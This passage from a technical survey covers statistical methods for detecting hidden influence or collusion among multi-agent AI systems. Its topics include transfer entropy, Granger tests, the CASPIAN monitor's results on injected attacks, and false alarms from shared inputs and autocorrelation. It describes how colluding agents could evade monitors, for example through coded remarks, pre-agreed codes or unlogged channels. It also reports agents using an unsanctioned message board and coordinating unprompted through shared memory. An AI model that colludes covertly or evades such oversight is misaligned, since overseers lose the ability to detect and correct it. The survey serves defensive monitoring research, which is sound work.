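The estimate is also too low when the scoring model can't interpret A's messages. Suppose that "demand looks steady" is a code for "add four dollars" and B obeys it. A scoring model that can't decode the remark may give B's reply the same probability with and without it, making the estimate zero however strong the influence is. Agreement among several scoring models is weak evidence that there is no influence, because none of them would be able to decode the remark.

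Language models can score tool calls in a similar way. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer the direction of influence between two short series of alarms, each observed only once. The method replaces event names with random symbols so that the model cannot rely on their meanings, and repeats short sequences to give it more to learn from. It then compares p(X) × p(Y|X) with p(Y) × p(X|Y) and chooses the direction with the higher value. This approach outperformed standard methods on synthetic data and IT-monitoring records.

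With true probabilities, however, the two products are always equal, since both are the probability of X and Y together. Any difference arises because the scoring model predicts more accurately in one direction, which Prasad and colleagues assume is the direction from cause to effect. They also assume that one series causes the other. The method might help an overseer who already knows that two agents' tool calls are linked, but it cannot show that they are linked.

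### Combining messages, memory and tools

A monitor that reads only messages misses other routes of influence. For example, A might write a false price into a shared file that B reads five turns later, without the two ever exchanging a message. *CASPIAN* therefore estimates influence separately for four channels and uses different features to describe the events in each.

| Channel | Event in the log | Features |
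|---|---|---|
| Messages | A message, reply or other output | Text embedding, sender and recipient, position in the run |
| Memory | A read or write in shared memory | Embedding of the content, type of operation, which item |
| Tools | A tool call and its output | Name of the tool, arguments, output, type of result |
| Execution | How the agent ran | Tokens used, delay, completion, errors |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each pair of agents and each channel, CASPIAN averages the embeddings of a turn's events into one for the source and one for the target. It keeps a running average of the target's earlier embeddings to summarise the target's history. It estimates how much of the target's current behaviour this history explains, and measures how strongly the source's behaviour is related to the rest.

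To do this quickly, CASPIAN rescales each number by rank and treats the results as jointly Gaussian, so it can calculate the dependence from correlations alone. In the simplest case, with one number each for source, target and history, the conditional mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between source and target after subtracting from each what the history predicts. A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.32 bits.

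CASPIAN calls this a form of conditional transfer entropy, but the measure compares the source's and target's behaviour in the same turn, so it is closer to the same-turn term of directed information. That term is symmetric, so the direction comes from the source and target that the log records for each event. CASPIAN also considers only links that the system's known structure allows, so it could miss a channel the designers did not know about, such as the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used.

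Short runs are a problem here as well. If the source, target and history each consisted of ten numbers, CASPIAN would have to estimate 465 variances and covariances, perhaps from a few dozen turns. It stabilises these estimates by shrinking them towards a simpler pattern, but a single influence value is still likely to be noisy. CASPIAN looks for changes in the influences among all the agents together, rather than comparing single values with a null distribution.

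### The spectral test

After each turn, CASPIAN combines the four channels into a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target. It then calculates the two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. If agent A influences every other agent and no others have influence, only λ₁ is above zero. If agent C also begins to influence agent D, λ₂ rises.

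CASPIAN issues a warning when the total λ₁ + λ₂ grows, λ₁ grows, and the gap 1 − λ₂/λ₁ shrinks. For example, if λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.2 to 0.9, the total rises from 1.2 to 2.1 and the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.25, so all three conditions hold. The conditions are meant to distinguish a spreading attack, in which separate patterns of influence begin to reinforce one another, from the bursts of activity that ordinary teamwork can produce.

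CASPIAN turns a warning into an immediate alarm if there is a strong enough path of influence through the system and either a "phase shift" or a spread across several channels. Otherwise, it monitors the system for 1/gap turns, rounded up (four in the example). It then raises the alarm if the warning held in at least half of those turns and at least one of them had a phase shift or a spread across channels.

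The phase-shift condition in CASPIAN filters out no false alarms, because every turn with a warning also has a phase shift. CASPIAN defines a phase shift as occurring when the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ exceeds the fall in the gap. That fall equals the rise in λ₂/λ₁, and the relative change is the same rise divided by the previous ratio. Since the previous ratio is below 1, the relative change is always larger.

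### How well CASPIAN detects injected attacks

The evaluation used 727 scenarios, 558 with an attack and 169 without, from two collections of attacks on groups of agents. In a typical attack, someone plants a malicious instruction, a corrupted memory item or a false tool output with one agent, and it spreads to the others. Each scenario ran in four multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which gave 2,908 traces.

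On AutoGen, CASPIAN had an AUROC of 0.942. A language-model judge that read the full trace reached 0.811, and the best competing detector, which analyses the network of communication between agents, reached 0.818. At a false-positive rate of 5%, CASPIAN caught 87% of the attacks and the full-trace judge caught 71%. CASPIAN also works during the run, while the judge needs the complete trace.

The results for LLM Debate are less clear, because CASPIAN reports an AUROC of 0.915 in one table and 0.875 in another for the same underlying model. The lower figure fits better with the results for each kind of attack, which range from 0.858 to 0.894. Even the lower figure is well above the full-trace judge's 0.765.

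The evaluation also tested which parts of the method matter by changing them one at a time, across all the frameworks and attacks.

| Version | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between agents' behaviour | 0.748 | 53% |
| Mutual information without conditioning | 0.797 | 60% |
| Full conditional transfer entropy | 0.908 | 75% |
| CASPIAN's faster estimate | 0.906 | 79% |
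| CASPIAN with messages only | 0.806 | 61% |

Cosine similarity measures only how alike two lists of numbers are, so agents that discuss the same task can score highly without influencing each other. Mutual information detects other relations too, but it still counts behaviour that the target's own past would have predicted. Conditioning on that past raised the AUROC by 0.11, which is good evidence that conditioning helps trace injected attacks. Using the other three channels as well as messages raised the AUROC by almost as much.

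CASPIAN also predicts which agent an attack began with. Its top prediction was correct in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the framework and the collection. It identified the origin, the main relay and the main amplifier all correctly in only 33% to 51%. An overseer could use these predictions to decide which agent to investigate first, but they are too unreliable to support an accusation.

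None of this tests covert collusion. The spectral test looks for the change that occurs when an injected attack begins to disturb a system that was working normally. Sellers who had agreed on a code before the log began might show no such change. One of the collections includes scenarios labelled "colluding", but the results combine them with two other kinds of coordination attack. CASPIAN leaves attackers who adapt to the monitor for future work, so its AUROC is weak evidence of how well it would detect agents that try to keep their influence low.

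Honest agents can also become strongly dependent. Batra and colleagues studied debates in which each model could openly read the others' answers. They converted the correlation ρ between three debaters' successes and errors into an effective number of independent voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ). On questions where the debaters had first disagreed, this number was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 when the models reconsidered their answers without seeing the others'. A monitor that used strong dependence as its only criterion would have flagged these debates.

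### Measuring whole groups

Tests on pairs of agents can miss a dependence that appears only in a larger group, as when C buys if A and B make the same move and sells if they differ. Partial information decomposition separates such cases by dividing the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

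Redundant information is available from either source, as when two agents forward the same bulletin. Unique information comes from only one source, and synergistic information requires both, as in C's case. Since each source has its own unique term, there are four unknowns, but mutual information supplies only three equations, so the analyst has to add a definition of redundancy. A common definition is the smaller of the two sources' individual contributions. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that no definition is best for every purpose and note that the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more variables.

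In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied the method to 600 games, each played by ten copies of GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages or see one another's guesses. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. A third of the games used plain instructions, another third added a persona for each agent, and the rest added both personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

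The games were short, so Riedl simplified the data heavily. He subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into two bins. He also analysed pairs and triplets of agents rather than all ten at once. One of his tests measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting both of their next guesses.

A positive value in this test does not by itself show interaction. Suppose two sellers ignore each other, and each repeats its own previous move 90% of the time. Each seller's last move gives 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next moves, and the two together give 1.06. The common rule counts 0.53 of those bits as redundant and the other 0.53 as "synergy". Riedl guards against such results by comparing the observed values with those from shuffled data, including copies that keep each agent's own pattern but shift it in time.

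His other main test measures how much the group's current error predicts about its next error, beyond the sum of what the agents' separate guesses predict. Only about 3.5% of the games had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the p-values from all the games, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Many games must therefore have had moderately low p-values without being significant on their own. A weak effect present in most games would produce this pattern, but so would a small, consistent error in the null distribution. A version of the test that corrected for bias and trends over time also gave positive results in all three conditions. An overseer with only one game's log would usually have found nothing significant.

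Applying the decomposition to text is harder still. Goodall and colleagues used it to measure how two premises in a student essay together predict the claim they support. Synergy averaged 0.32 bits per token for real arguments, but 0.51 when the premises came from unrelated essays. They attribute this to the redundancy rule, which assigns most of the remaining information to synergy when neither source is informative alone. The results also depended on the scoring model. With LLaMA, redundancy in the real arguments was about twice as large as synergy, while with Phi-3 synergy was about seven times as large as redundancy.

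Riedl's conditions differed most clearly in how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. After correction for bias, this measure was close to zero with plain instructions or personas alone. It was clearly positive when the agents were also told to think about the others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), although success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. The added instruction produced this pattern even though the only information passing between the agents was the feedback that all ten received. An overseer who found the same pattern among sellers therefore could not infer from it that they had a hidden channel.

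## False alarms from shared inputs

Suppose a news feed publishes a random bit each turn, 0 or 1 with equal odds. Agent A repeats each bit one turn later, and agent B repeats it two turns later. The agents never interact or see each other's moves. B's past moves don't help predict its next one, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A's previous move removes that uncertainty because it is the same bit that B is about to repeat. The transfer entropy from A to B is therefore 1 bit per turn, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and from B to A it is zero. An overseer who saw only the agents' moves would probably conclude that B was following A.

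If the overseer also has the feed, it can remove the false link by conditioning on the feed's history. The bit from two turns ago determines B's next move, so A's past adds nothing and the conditional transfer entropy is zero. But the overseer has to include enough of that history. Conditioning on only the latest bit leaves the transfer entropy at 1 bit, because B has not yet reacted to that bit.

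### What AI agents share

Like the feed, market prices and retrieved documents change during a session and may reach different agents at different times. A deadline can make several agents call the same tools more often as it approaches, and the agent that starts earliest will seem to lead the others. A slow server delays everyone's replies, which makes their timestamps correlated. A system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives) usually stays the same throughout a session, so it can't by itself make two agents' moves rise and fall together unless an analyst pools sessions that used different versions of the prompt.

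The shared input may also be something that nobody regards as information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, had groups of four agents decide whether to participate in a task, with a target of one third participating. The agents could not communicate, and each prompt included a long random identifier unrelated to the decision. When all four agents received the same identifier, 91% of the groups running on GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those on Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. In earlier tests on single agents, these models tended to participate if the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its range, which suggests why agents with the same identifier made the same choice.

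Giving each agent its own identifier solved the problem only if the identifiers were fully random. A common format, UUIDv7, begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond share their leading digits. With UUIDv7 identifiers, 95% and 93% of the agents participated. Ezaki and colleagues also told the agents to choose randomly and independently, but 61% and 69% of the groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous. An overseer whose log omitted the identifiers would see agents acting in unison without exchanging messages.

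A shared file or cache is a channel between agents, not just an input, if they can write to it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that coordinated through a shared store although nobody had asked them to collaborate or told them that the store was shared. The agents succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 simulated worlds in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another. They never did when each agent had a private store with the same interface.

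### Copies of one model

Copies of one model might seem certain to set off false alarms, because they respond alike to so many things. But a language model only turns its input into a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler then picks the tokens using random numbers. If the random numbers are independent, so are the two copies' outputs once their inputs are known:

P(a, b | x_A, x_B) = P(a | x_A) × P(b | x_B)

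Here a and b are the outputs, and x_A and x_B are the complete inputs, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. The shared weights make the copies respond similarly to similar inputs, but create no other dependence between their outputs. If the outputs remain dependent after conditioning on x_A and x_B, either the log omits an input or the agents have a channel between them.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to estimation questions from teams of identical copies of 15 open models, before any communication. Across questions, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, since both tended to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction. Measuring each error against the model's average for that question left correlations of up to 0.65, because some runs had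 used different versions of the prompt. Measuring errors against the average for the same question in the same run reduced the correlations to between −0.010 and +0.032, so almost all the apparent dependence came from the question and the prompt.

The argument fails if the random numbers are not independent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had single models answer a set of questions many times and checked whether different questions tended to be right or wrong on the same passes. In twelve runs with a separate random seed for each answer, he found no detectable link, although the test could miss links confined to a few questions. When all the answers in a pass shared a seed, clear links appeared, because a random number that favoured the letter B at one step favoured it in every answer that gave its letter at that step. Two agents with the same seed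 could be linked in the same way. A cache would also break the argument if it returned agent A's stored reply when agent B made the same request. The overseer can treat seeds and cached replies as further inputs if the log records them.

A harder problem in practice is that full prompts can run to thousands of tokens and seldom recur, so the overseer can't estimate these probabilities by counting. The overseer has to summarise the prompts instead, and the summaries may omit the details that the agents share.

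### Different models, similar mistakes

Running the agents on different models reduces this dependence less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and on another 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even after the analysis controlled for a shared developer or architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

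Newer models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when leading models from different providers judge other models' answers, their errors correlate at 0.42 on average, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

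Larger groups can fail together more often than tests on pairs would suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted far fewer shared failures, and the gap remained when the pool included only one model per provider. An overseer who relied on pairwise correlations would therefore underestimate how often honest agents all make the same unusual move.

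These correlations can all arise without contact, because the models receive the same question and some questions mislead almost every model. A fairer baseline is how each model usually responds to the same situation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) does this for trading agents by fitting a separate regression of each agent's action on the observable state of the market. It then measures the correlation between agents' residuals, the parts of their actions that the regressions don't explain, in new scenarios. This removes shared reactions to the market only if the regressions capture them. If two agents both tend to sell after large price changes in either direction, linear regressions would miss that habit and it would remain in both agents' residuals.

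### Conditioning on recorded inputs

If the log contains the shared inputs, the simplest remedy is to add them to the test. *VARX Granger analysis* describes a Granger test that includes recorded outside inputs at several delays and estimates their effects together with those of the other series. Goodall and colleagues' semantic transfer entropy has no term for private prompts or outside feeds, so two agents that discuss the same unlogged bulletin could seem to influence each other.

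The record of the input also has to be accurate. Suppose A misreads the news feed in 10% of turns and B copies A, including its mistakes. This is real influence, and the transfer entropy from A to B, conditional on the feed, is 0.47 bits. Now suppose the agents have no contact and read the feed perfectly, but the log records the feed wrongly in 10% of turns. The conditional transfer entropy is again 0.47 bits, and the two logs are statistically identical. Telling these cases apart requires outside knowledge of how reliable the log is.

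If an overseer doesn't know which inputs matter and conditions on everything in the log, real influence becomes harder to detect. In *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017) show this with 468 months of climate data, in which Pacific sea temperatures affect air temperatures in British Columbia two months later. They added an artificial variable that had no effect on British Columbia. When this variable was also unrelated to the Pacific, the test detected the true link in 85% of simulations. When the Pacific drove it, detection fell to 53%, because the variable duplicated some of the Pacific's information. Adding six more irrelevant variables reduced detection to 40%. The problem is worse in the metal market, where the past five asks and bids of ten traders make 50 values and a session has only 30 rounds, so a regression on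 all 50 would have more weights than observations.

Runge and colleagues' method, PCMCI, handles this much better. It first runs tests to find the few past values that each variable seems to depend on. It then tests each possible link, conditioning only on the values selected for the source and the target. In the climate example, PCMCI detected the true link in more than 80% of simulations, even with all the extra variables. However, it assumes that the data include every common cause, so if the feed is missing from the log, PCMCI can find a false link from A to B just as an ordinary test would.

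### Methods for hidden inputs

Partial Granger causality tries to correct for a missing input by using a third agent as a stand-in. If a hidden bulletin affects both B and C, the regressions that predict their next moves will tend to make errors at the same time. The method subtracts the part of B's error that C's error explains:

remaining variance = var(e_B) − cov(e_B, e_C)² / var(e_C)

where e_B and e_C are the errors. It then checks whether A's past reduces this remaining variance. In effect, the test conditions on C's current move as well as its past.

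Whether this works depends on when C receives the input. In the feed example, if C repeats each bit after one turn, as A does, an ordinary conditional test is enough, because C's past already contains the bit that B is about to repeat. If C repeats it after two turns, at the same time as B, the ordinary test fails and the partial one works. If C repeats it after three turns, both fail. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) points out that the partial method can compensate only for hidden inputs that affect all the modelled variables. *Construction of functional brain connectivity networks from fMRI data* reports that, according to the work that introduced the method, these inputs must affect every measured variable equally for their influence to be removed completely. Hidden inputs will rarely affect agents with different instructions equally.

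*Does partial Granger causality really eliminate the influence of exogenous inputs* (2012) objects that the original work on partial Granger causality reported negative values, which make little sense for a measure of improved prediction, and calls this a serious flaw. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) proposes a replacement. Still, one comparison found that partial Granger causality performed better than the ordinary conditional test when there were unknown hidden inputs.

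Causal discovery methods can sometimes identify a hidden cause from the pattern of dependence. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) extends PCMCI to do this, in a method called LPCMCI. LPCMCI draws a double-headed arrow between two variables when neither causes the other and a hidden common cause links them. Suppose the current asks of sellers A and B are related, and each seller's ask depends partly on its own previous ask. If A's current ask influenced B's, A's previous ask would normally be related to B's current ask too. If it isn't, A's ask is not the cause. If B's previous ask is also unrelated to A's current ask, the remaining explanation is a hidden common cause.

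Gerhardus and Runge tried LPCMCI on three years of daily water flow at three points in the Danube basin. The Iller flows into the Danube upstream of the station at Dillingen, while the Isar joins downstream of it. LPCMCI correctly drew a double-headed arrow between the Iller and the Isar, which share the same weather but do not feed each other. With most settings, it also found that the Iller feeds the Danube. With some settings, however, its output also included an effect of the Isar on the flow at Dillingen, which would require water to run upstream.

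The method also has trouble with the feed example. A's moves there do not depend on its earlier moves, so the reasoning about A's previous ask does not apply. LPCMCI could use the order of events to rule out B influencing A, but it would not determine whether A influences B or a hidden cause drives both.

LPCMCI is a poor fit for AI agent logs in other ways. It assumes that behaviour is stable over time and that no two effects exactly cancel. In simulations with discrete variables, such as "accept" and "refuse", it did no better than older methods, and there is no proof that it keeps false positives at the chosen rate. Reiser (2022) evaluated it separately in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* and found it much better than random guessing but far from optimal. It did worst on links with a time delay, which an overseer needs in order to detect directed influence.

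### When conditioning misleads

Choosing which rounds to keep can create a statistical link between unconnected sellers, just as conditioning on their average ask can. Suppose A and B each toss a fair coin to decide whether to raise their ask, and the platform saves a round only if at least one of them raises. In a saved round, it is equally likely that both raised, only A raised, or only B raised. Whenever A holds in these rounds, B is certain to raise. Their moves now share 0.25 bits of mutual information, and the sellers look a little as if they are taking turns. This link arises only because the platform selected rounds by an outcome that depends on both sellers' moves. An overseer who examines only the sessions that triggered an alarm takes a similar risk. LPCMCI does not protect against this error because it assumes there is no such selection.

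The opposite mistake is to condition on something that carries the influence, such as another agent or the market price. Sellers' asks help set the price, even though it looks like a shared input. If B reads only the price, and A moves the price to signal to B, then conditioning on the price hides the signal. Conditioning on B's complete prompt hides even more, because the prompt already contains any message from A that B has read. Even open instructions from A would appear to have no influence. A test that conditions on full prompts is therefore useful for finding hidden channels, but it can't measure how much A influences B overall.

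A rule from causal inference, the back-door criterion, says which variables to include. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, explain that the chosen variables must not be effects of A's move, and must block every path between A's move and B's that begins with a cause of A's move. If a set of variables u meets both conditions, the log can show what B would do if someone forced A to make the move a:

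P(b | do a) = Σ P(b | a, u) × P(u)

The formula sums over all values of u, and the log must contain every combination of a and u that the formula needs. The log in the original feed example lacks some of these combinations because A never departs from the feed. The log would look the same if B ignored the feed and copied A, so the zero conditional transfer entropy does not prove that B is independent of A.

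### Does transfer entropy measure a flow?

Even when the log contains every relevant input, it is unclear what a transfer entropy of 1 bit measures. *Information Flows?*, by James, Barnett and Crutchfield, argues that information flows from one agent to another only if the second has information caused by the first's past alone. Suppose agents A and B toss fair coins, and agent C buys if their previous tosses matched and sells if they differed. The transfer entropies from A to C and from B to C are both zero, although the two tosses together determine C's move. Conditioning on the other agent's past raises each value to 1 bit. The values then add up to 2 bits, but C's move has only 1 bit of uncertainty, so they can't be separate amounts that A and B each sent.

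The reason is that conditioning removes redundant information but adds synergistic information. A later measure, intrinsic transfer entropy, excludes the synergistic part. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) checks whether intrinsic transfer entropy equals ordinary transfer entropy. If it does, no joint effect complicates the interpretation.

Lizier and Prokopenko had drawn a related distinction seven years before this critique. They use transfer entropy for information transfer, meaning how much knowing the source helps to predict the target. For causal effect, meaning how much changing the source would change the target, they use a measure that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani had proposed. In its simplest form, it is

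flow(A→B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | do a) × log₂ [p(b | do a) / Σ p(a′) p(b | do a′)]

where the sums run over A's and B's possible moves. In the feed example, forcing A to move differently changes nothing about B, so the flow is zero although the transfer entropy is 1 bit. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes that replacing the forced moves in this formula with observed ones gives ordinary mutual information. The reverse can happen too. If A alternates between two moves out of habit and B copies each one a turn later, the transfer entropy is zero, but forcing A to break the pattern would change B's next move, so the flow is 1 bit.

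Lizier and Prokopenko found both kinds of disagreement in a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells, each updated from its own state and those of its two neighbours. In regions where the cells repeated a regular pattern, transfer entropy was close to zero but the causal flow was strong. Transfer entropy was positive between cells two places apart, which cannot influence each other in a single step, until they conditioned on the cells in between, much as in the feed example. From one cell to the next, the average causal flow was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy was 0.521 bits when they conditioned on the other neighbour and used only one step of the target's past, but 0.193 bits with 16 steps. A longer history is better for measuring what A adds to a prediction of B, but a short one that contains only B's actual causes can be a better guide to causal effect.

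Interventions don't resolve every difficulty. *Information Flows?* conjectures that Ay and Polani's measure also fails to separate individual from joint influence. The case where B reverses its previous move if A's coin lands heads and repeats it if the coin lands tails supports this. If B's previous move is random, forcing the coin to land heads leaves B's next move at even odds, so the flow is zero. If the experimenter also fixes B's previous move, the flow is 1 bit. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the system when nobody interferes. For example, if an overseer forced seller A to post random asks, seller B might conclude that their understanding had ended and start a price war.

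## False alarms from autocorrelation and from testing many pairs

Two agents can look linked even if they have never been in contact and share no inputs. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, the statistician Udny Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula, this is 6.45 standard errors from zero, and the odds against getting such a result by chance are many millions to one. Yule still thought it was a fluke. The formula assumes that each year's value is independent of the previous year's, but both series fell fairly steadily for decades, so the 46 pairs of values were little more than a single observation that both went down.

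The cause is autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble its recent past. The usual measure is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and the same series one step earlier. Sellers' asks typically have a high lag-one autocorrelation, because a seller that asks for $94 in one round will probably ask for about $94 in the next.

Yule illustrated the problem with two regular waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a whole cycle is zero. But a short stretch of each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation within it is close to +1 or −1. In samples shorter than a cycle, the most common correlations were those furthest from the true value of zero. More data does not always help. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous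 one plus a random step. Even with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. The steps do not show this effect, so an analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by studying changes in price instead of prices.

### How much evidence a log contains

For series that are less extreme than random walks, an analyst can calculate how much evidence is left. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate the correlation equally precisely. If the series are unrelated and each value depends only on the one before, it is approximately

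n_eff = n × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

where n is the number of rounds and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two lag-one autocorrelations. *On Bartlett's Test for Correlation Between Time Series* traces the formula to a suggestion by the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1935. The product appears because a chance match lasts only if both series persist. If A and B both happen to be above average in this round, they will probably both be above average in the next one too, and the test counts the same coincidence twice. If either series has no autocorrelation, the product is zero and the ordinary test is sound.

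Suppose two unrelated sellers each have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9 over 200 rounds. The product of the two autocorrelations is 0.81, so the effective sample size is 200 × 0.19/1.81, or about 21. An ordinary 5% test treats the rounds as independent and raises an alarm when the correlation between the sellers is beyond about ±0.14. But with an effective sample size of 21, that correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the test raises a false alarm about half the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

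| Lag-one autocorrelation of both series | Effective sample size (of 200) | False alarms from a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 68 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 21 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 66% |

A longer log would not reduce these false-alarm rates, because the effective sample size stays the same fraction of the total. The formula is also unreliable for short logs. In a 30-round session of the metal market, autocorrelations of 0.9 would leave about three effective observations. *On Bartlett's Test* identifies almost this case (30 points, autocorrelations of 0.9) as one where the approximation works poorly.

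Conversation logs can be just as autocorrelated. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, calculated 66 measures for each turn of 202 conversations between people and language models. The average lag-one autocorrelation ranged from 0.06, for how far the meaning moved between turns, to 0.93, for running totals. Ordinary tests found 81 associations between these measures and labels such as "malicious", but only 47 survived a correction for dependence between turns. Part of that correction uses (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the autocorrelation of the measure alone. This is stricter than the two-series formula unless the label almost never changes, so some of the 34 rejected associations may have been real.

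### Why a Granger test is safer but can still fail

A Granger test already accounts for B's own past. If its regression fully captures how B's moves depend on its earlier moves, the errors have no autocorrelation, and chance matches between them and A's past don't persist. If the regression includes too few lags, some of that dependence stays in the errors. If A's moves are autocorrelated as well, the test again counts one coincidence several times.

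Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, measured how often autocorrelation causes false alarms. They simulated unrelated series of 512 points, 1,000 times for each setting, and filtered them to smooth out rapid changes. Smoothing raised the autocorrelation, and with it the false-alarm rate of the standard Granger tests. The tests converged to the correct rate in longer series, but in one example this took about 100,000 points.

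They then took brain-scan series of 800 points from different people, so that any link between them was spurious, and filtered them as neuroscientists often do. With the false-alarm rate nominally set at 5%, a standard test of mutual information gave false alarms in 41.8% of cases. The Granger test did so in 16.9% when the number of lags was fitted to the data (typically about 18) and in 66% when it was fixed at 100. Extra lags raised the rate because each one added a term whose evidence the test overstated. The Granger figures come from a chi-squared version, which relies on a large-sample approximation. The F test described earlier allows for the number of fitted weights and did better in the simulations, but it also gave too many false alarms after filtering.

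A common remedy, prewhitening, fits a model of one series' own past, uses it to filter both series, and tests the filtered series. In the brain data, this raised the Granger test's false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 90.5%. Cliff and colleagues instead keep the Granger statistic and change its null distribution. They split the statistic into one partial correlation for each lag, then use the autocorrelation left in the errors to calculate an effective sample size for each. This lowered the false-alarm rates to 5.5% with fitted lags and 6.5% with 100 lags. The corrected test assumes linear, Gaussian behaviour that is stable over time, so it suits prices better than choices such as "accept" or "refuse".

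Nearest-neighbour estimates of transfer entropy have a related problem because, in a slowly changing log, the points nearest to a given round are often the rounds before and after it. Analysts can exclude points that are close in time, as Schreiber recommended. Cliff and colleagues note that this works in practice but has no theoretical guarantee, and that analysts often forget to do it.

An overseer can easily filter a log without meaning to, for example by taking a moving average. Each 20-turn average of an agent's message count shares 19 of its 20 values with the next, and Schessl found an autocorrelation of 0.91 for measures of this kind. Testing the raw counts is safer.

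Drift causes a different failure. Suppose that both sellers slowly raise their asks as they learn the market, with random variation around the trend. Each seller's last ask is then a noisy measure of how far the trend has gone, so using A's last ask along with B's improves the forecast of B's next ask, even though B never looks at A. Adding the round number to both regressions solves this if the trend is linear, but learning trends seldom are.

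Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, shows that simple tests can fail badly on drifting data. He simulated ten neurons and an unrelated behaviour over 200 trials, and an ordinary regression found a significant relation in all 1,000 simulations. When he checked the predictions on randomly chosen trials left out of the fitting, the neurons still seemed to predict the behaviour every time, because each omitted trial had near-identical neighbours in the fitted data. Predicting only later trials reduced the false alarm rate to 1% for a behaviour that switched between two states, but the rate was still 61% for one that drifted.

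### Building a null distribution

An overseer can build the null distribution from altered copies of the log (surrogate data) instead of correcting a formula. The overseer calculates the transfer entropy for the real log and for each copy. If k of M copies score at least as high as the real log, the p-value is (k + 1)/(M + 1). The p-value is reliable only to the extent that the copies break any link between agents but keep each agent's own pattern.

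The simplest way to make comparison series is to shuffle the order of A's asks. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) explains why this is generally invalid for time series. The shuffled asks jump around from round to round, so they rarely stay in step with B's for long. By comparison, two unrelated sellers whose asks both change slowly will look unusually closely matched.

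A circular shift moves A's whole series along by, say, ten rounds and puts the part that runs off the end back at the beginning. This keeps the order but usually creates an artificial jump where the end of the series meets the start. Phase randomisation splits the series into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them back together. The copies have the same linear autocorrelation as the original, but an ask that stays at $94 for ten rounds and then jumps to $98 becomes one that fluctuates continuously. Yuan and Shou note that the method is valid for stationary Gaussian series, but agents' choices are not Gaussian. Both methods produced far too many false alarms in Harris's simulations.

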